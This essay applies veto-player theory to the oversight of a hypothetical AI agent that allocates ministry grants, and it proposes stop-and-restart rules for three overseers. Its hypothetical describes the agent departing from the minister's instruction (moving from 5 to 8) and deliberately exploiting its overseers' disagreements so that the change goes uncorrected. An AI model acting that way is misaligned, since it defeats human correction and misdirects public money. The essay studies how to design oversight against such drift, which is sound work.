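He assumes that each veto player prefers whichever outcome is closer to her own ideal. A proposal can then replace the status quo only if it is closer to every veto player's ideal. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their ideals, the fewer proposals can replace the status quo. Under the Single European Act of 1987, for example, EU governments began to decide many matters by a qualified majority instead of unanimously. They then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. Governments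 willing to give up their vetoes presumably also wanted more legislation, so the new voting rule may not be the only cause.

Adding a veto player makes no difference if her preferred outcome lies between those of two existing veto players, because she will also prefer any change that both of them prefer.

### Three overseers at 2, 5 and 8

The ministry's dispute is over how much of the money goes to the city, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (all). A council of rural districts wants 2, a parliamentary committee wants 5 and the city council wants 8. The minister told the agent to keep to 5, but it has moved to 8.

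If all three overseers must agree to correct the agent, the city council refuses and the move stands. If two are enough, the rural council and the committee restore 5. If any one overseer could have vetoed the move before it took effect, either of those two would have done so.

Unanimity and the prior veto both let any overseer refuse, but a refusal under the prior veto keeps the agent at 5, while a refusal under unanimity, after the agent has moved, keeps it at 8. Tsebelis (2002) notes in *Veto Players* that, strictly speaking, what matters is the default outcome, which is usually but not always the status quo. An agent that may act first and face review later can choose that default itself.

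The table shows how far the agent could move without correction if all its overseers had to agree:

| What the overseers want | Positions they would leave uncorrected |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 only |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 4 to 6 |
| 2 and 8 | 2 to 8 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 2 to 8 |

A single overseer who agreed with the minister would control the agent better than all three together. Even if the agent went to 9, the three would bring it back no lower than 7, because the city council prefers 9 to anything below 7.

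Majority voting also needs limits on what can be proposed. Suppose the agent is at 8, and the rural council may propose any new position, which the others can only accept or reject. It could propose 2.1, and the committee would accept because 2.1 is slightly closer to 5 than 8 is. The correction would miss the minister's target by almost as much as the agent did. The overseers should therefore vote only on whether to restore 5, and leave any other figure to the minister.

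### Delegates with divided principals

Political scientists call the gap between what legislators intended and what an agency does *bureaucratic drift*. Tsebelis argues that when there are many veto players, bureaucrats can play their principals off against one another, an argument he credits to Hammond and Knott's *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (1996). He cites research finding that the European Court of Justice became less activist after governments gave up unanimity, and that Germany's central bank was more independent when opposing majorities controlled the two chambers of parliament. He adds that division makes independence possible, but a given judge or official may not use it.

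An AI agent could use that room without intending to. If a developer trained it to avoid whatever its overseers reverse, it would learn to stay away from 9 but would get no signal against 8. The agent could also deliberately exploit the overseers' disagreement by introducing a change it knew one of them would defend.

Principals who expect to disagree can protect themselves by agreeing on strict limits first. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and colleagues, 1989) describes an agency's structure and procedures as a bargain between legislators and the president. Each will later be tempted to pull the agency away from the bargain, so they restrict one another in advance. The three overseers could likewise limit the city's share to between 45% and 55% before the agent starts work, and have the bank enforce the limit. Tsebelis cautions that principals who disagree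 too much may be able to agree only on a vague law, which leaves the delegate more discretion.

The best direct evidence is a survey of American federal executives from 2007 and 2008, reported in *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin, 2014). Executives were asked how many congressional committees actively oversaw their agency and how much influence Congress and the White House had over its policy. About 2,200 people in 128 agencies replied, a third of those invited. The more committees oversaw an agency, the less influence its executives thought Congress had relative to the president. Between agencies, an increase from one or two committees to three or four was associated with a drop of nearly a third of a standard deviation in Congress's perceived relative influence. Within agencies, the drop was about a tenth of a standard deviation.

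The study by Clinton and colleagues supports the claim that more overseers can mean less control, but it provides little evidence about disagreement. In weaker data on 30 agencies, they found an effect from the number of committees but none from the distance between the committees' political views. The committees may instead have found it hard to coordinate, or left the work to one another. The study also covers only one Congress, which faced a president of the other party, and it measures perceived influence. The influence Congress lost went to the White House, so a minister or digital unit acting alone at the ministry might gain more from divided overseers than the agent would.

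### One to stop, several to restart

If overseers could veto every decision in advance, the agent would stay at 5, but no group of overseers can consider 10,000 decisions a week. The ministry can get much of the same protection by letting any one overseer stop a change after it has begun and requiring two of the three to agree before it resumes. When the agent moves to 8, the rural council or the committee stops the new allocation and the agent goes back to 5. It stays there because only the city council wants to return to 8. The overseers' disagreement now keeps the agent to its instructions, whereas it protected the agent's departure from them when corrections had to be unanimous.

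Letting any one overseer stop the agent catches more faults but also causes more mistaken stops. If each overseer wrongly stops the agent in 2% of weeks, three overseers will cause a needless stop in about three weeks a year, and ten will cause one in nine or ten weeks a year. Only a few people should therefore have the power to stop the agent, even if many others can raise an alarm.

What the agent does while stopped matters as much as who stops it. *The Political Economy of Law*, published under the joint pen name McNollgast, calls the result of failing to agree the *reversionary policy*. It argues that people who control proposals have much more power when the reversionary policy is no policy at all, as with a budget that lapses. If a stop ended all grants, whoever drafted the terms of the restart could demand a great deal from overseers who wanted grants to resume. If the agent instead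 carried on at 5, overseers could reject a bad proposal with little to lose.

The agent has misread "current" since its first day, so returning to the previous settings would not help the 100 people it wrongly refuses each week. An overseer who stopped those refusals would need a different fallback, such as having a caseworker apply the ministry's written rule. The correction should not depend on a vote, because the grants register can prove the mistake.

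### Does this create a vetocracy?

Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, coined the word *vetocracy* for a system in which so many people can block decisions that nobody has enough power to make them. He argues that too many vetoes make American government less effective, and that paralysis can drive frustrated voters towards populists and authoritarians. An extreme historical example is the *liberum veto* of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, which let a single member of parliament end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers bribed members to use it, and a new constitution abolished it in 1791.

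The objection has some force, because a rule that makes stopping easy and restarting hard favours the status quo. Suppose an update would let the agent read scanned handwriting, and so decide 100 neglected applications a week. One nervous overseer could block the update, and the applicants would go on waiting. Tsebelis declines to call stability good or bad in general, since that depends on whether the status quo is worth keeping.

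Unlike the liberum veto, the proposed rule stops only one class of decisions, and two other overseers can lift the stop. If all three had to agree to a restart, one overseer could keep the agent stopped for good, which would be much closer to the Polish arrangement. So "several" should mean more than one but fewer than all.

Stopping an agent also differs from blocking a law. A deadlock in Congress leaves the problem the bill addressed unsolved, but when an overseer stops an agent, officials can decide the cases instead, as they did before the ministry bought it. This difference shrinks as the ministry dismisses its caseworkers. Once nobody else can do the work, stopping the agent stops the service, and overseers will hesitate to order it. To keep the stop usable, the ministry has to keep paying some people who can take over.

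Legislators who tie an agency tightly to today's bargain reduce bureaucratic drift but make it harder for a majority elected later to change course. Overseers should therefore have the power to stop only departures from the minister's published instructions, which a newly elected minister could change. Two overseers who like a departure should not be able to make it permanent, so a restart at any point other than 5 should also need the minister's signature.

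### Hostile stops and essential services

An overseer might stop the agent to embarrass the minister before an election or because somebody had bribed her, or somebody might stop it using her stolen password. If the other overseers must meet within three days, a hostile stop to all the agent's work would hold up about 4,300 decisions, while one limited to refusals that cite a current grant would hold up about 170. The ministry could therefore let one person stop a narrow class of decisions but require two to stop everything.

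An overseer who could repeat a stop an hour after the others lifted it would still have a permanent veto. A second stop on the same ground should therefore need another overseer's support, unless there is new evidence. The ministry should also publish each stop with its reason and the name of whoever ordered it.

Even an honest overseer may be tempted to bargain with her vote. McNollgast argues that where many people can block a law, its supporters often win agreement by offering local projects and favours to particular interests. If every overseer had to approve a restart, the last one to agree could ask for a new theatre in her district in return. If two votes out of three were enough, the other two could usually approve the restart without her.

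These protections are not enough where people depend on the payments. Suppose the agent also pays 1,000 households 300 euros each per week for winter heating, and 2% of the payments are mistaken. Stopping payments for a week would save 6,000 euros but leave 980 eligible households without the money. Here a single overseer should be able to stop refusals and cuts, but not payments. If she suspected large-scale fraud, she could hold the suspicious payments while the rest went out.

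Countries already vary the number of veto players by subject. Tsebelis gives the example of American monetary policy, which Congress has delegated to an independent agency so that decisions do not require both chambers and the President to agree.

### What the model leaves out

The three-overseer example assumes that everybody knows the agent's current position. In practice, the digital unit produces the figures, and the overseer who notices a change first may be the one who benefits from it. The city council would see the extra money arriving and have no reason to mention it. Each overseer therefore needs the same complete figures at the same time, including the amounts for each district.

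The model also assumes that overseers can act without effort. Suppose instead that the parliamentary committee dislikes organising a correction as much as it dislikes a policy one point away from its ideal of 5. It would then ignore any move to between 4 and 6, even if it could reverse the move alone. Several overseers may do worse, because each can hope that another will act, even when any one of them could stop the agent. The ministry could reduce this risk by making a named overseer responsible for checking each class of decisions, while leaving the others free to intervene.

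The example also reduces policy to one number, the city's share. If the overseers also cared about the size of awards, there might be no policy that a majority preferred to every alternative. Different pairs of overseers could then keep replacing one another's corrections, which is another reason to limit overseers to restoring the minister's instructions.

The model's most serious omission for an AI agent is speed, because it assumes the overseers respond before anything else happens. At the ministry, three days at 8 would send the city about 640,000 euros too much, and much of it would be spent before anyone could recover it, so large awards still need advance approval.

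Delay also gives power to whoever can wait longest. Tsebelis acknowledges that he leaves impatience out of his analysis, although he and Jeannette Money had earlier found that the House of Lords could kill bills it had no power to veto if it delayed them until an election. An overseer on a salary can wait for months, but a theatre company with rent to pay may accept a smaller grant to end the dispute.
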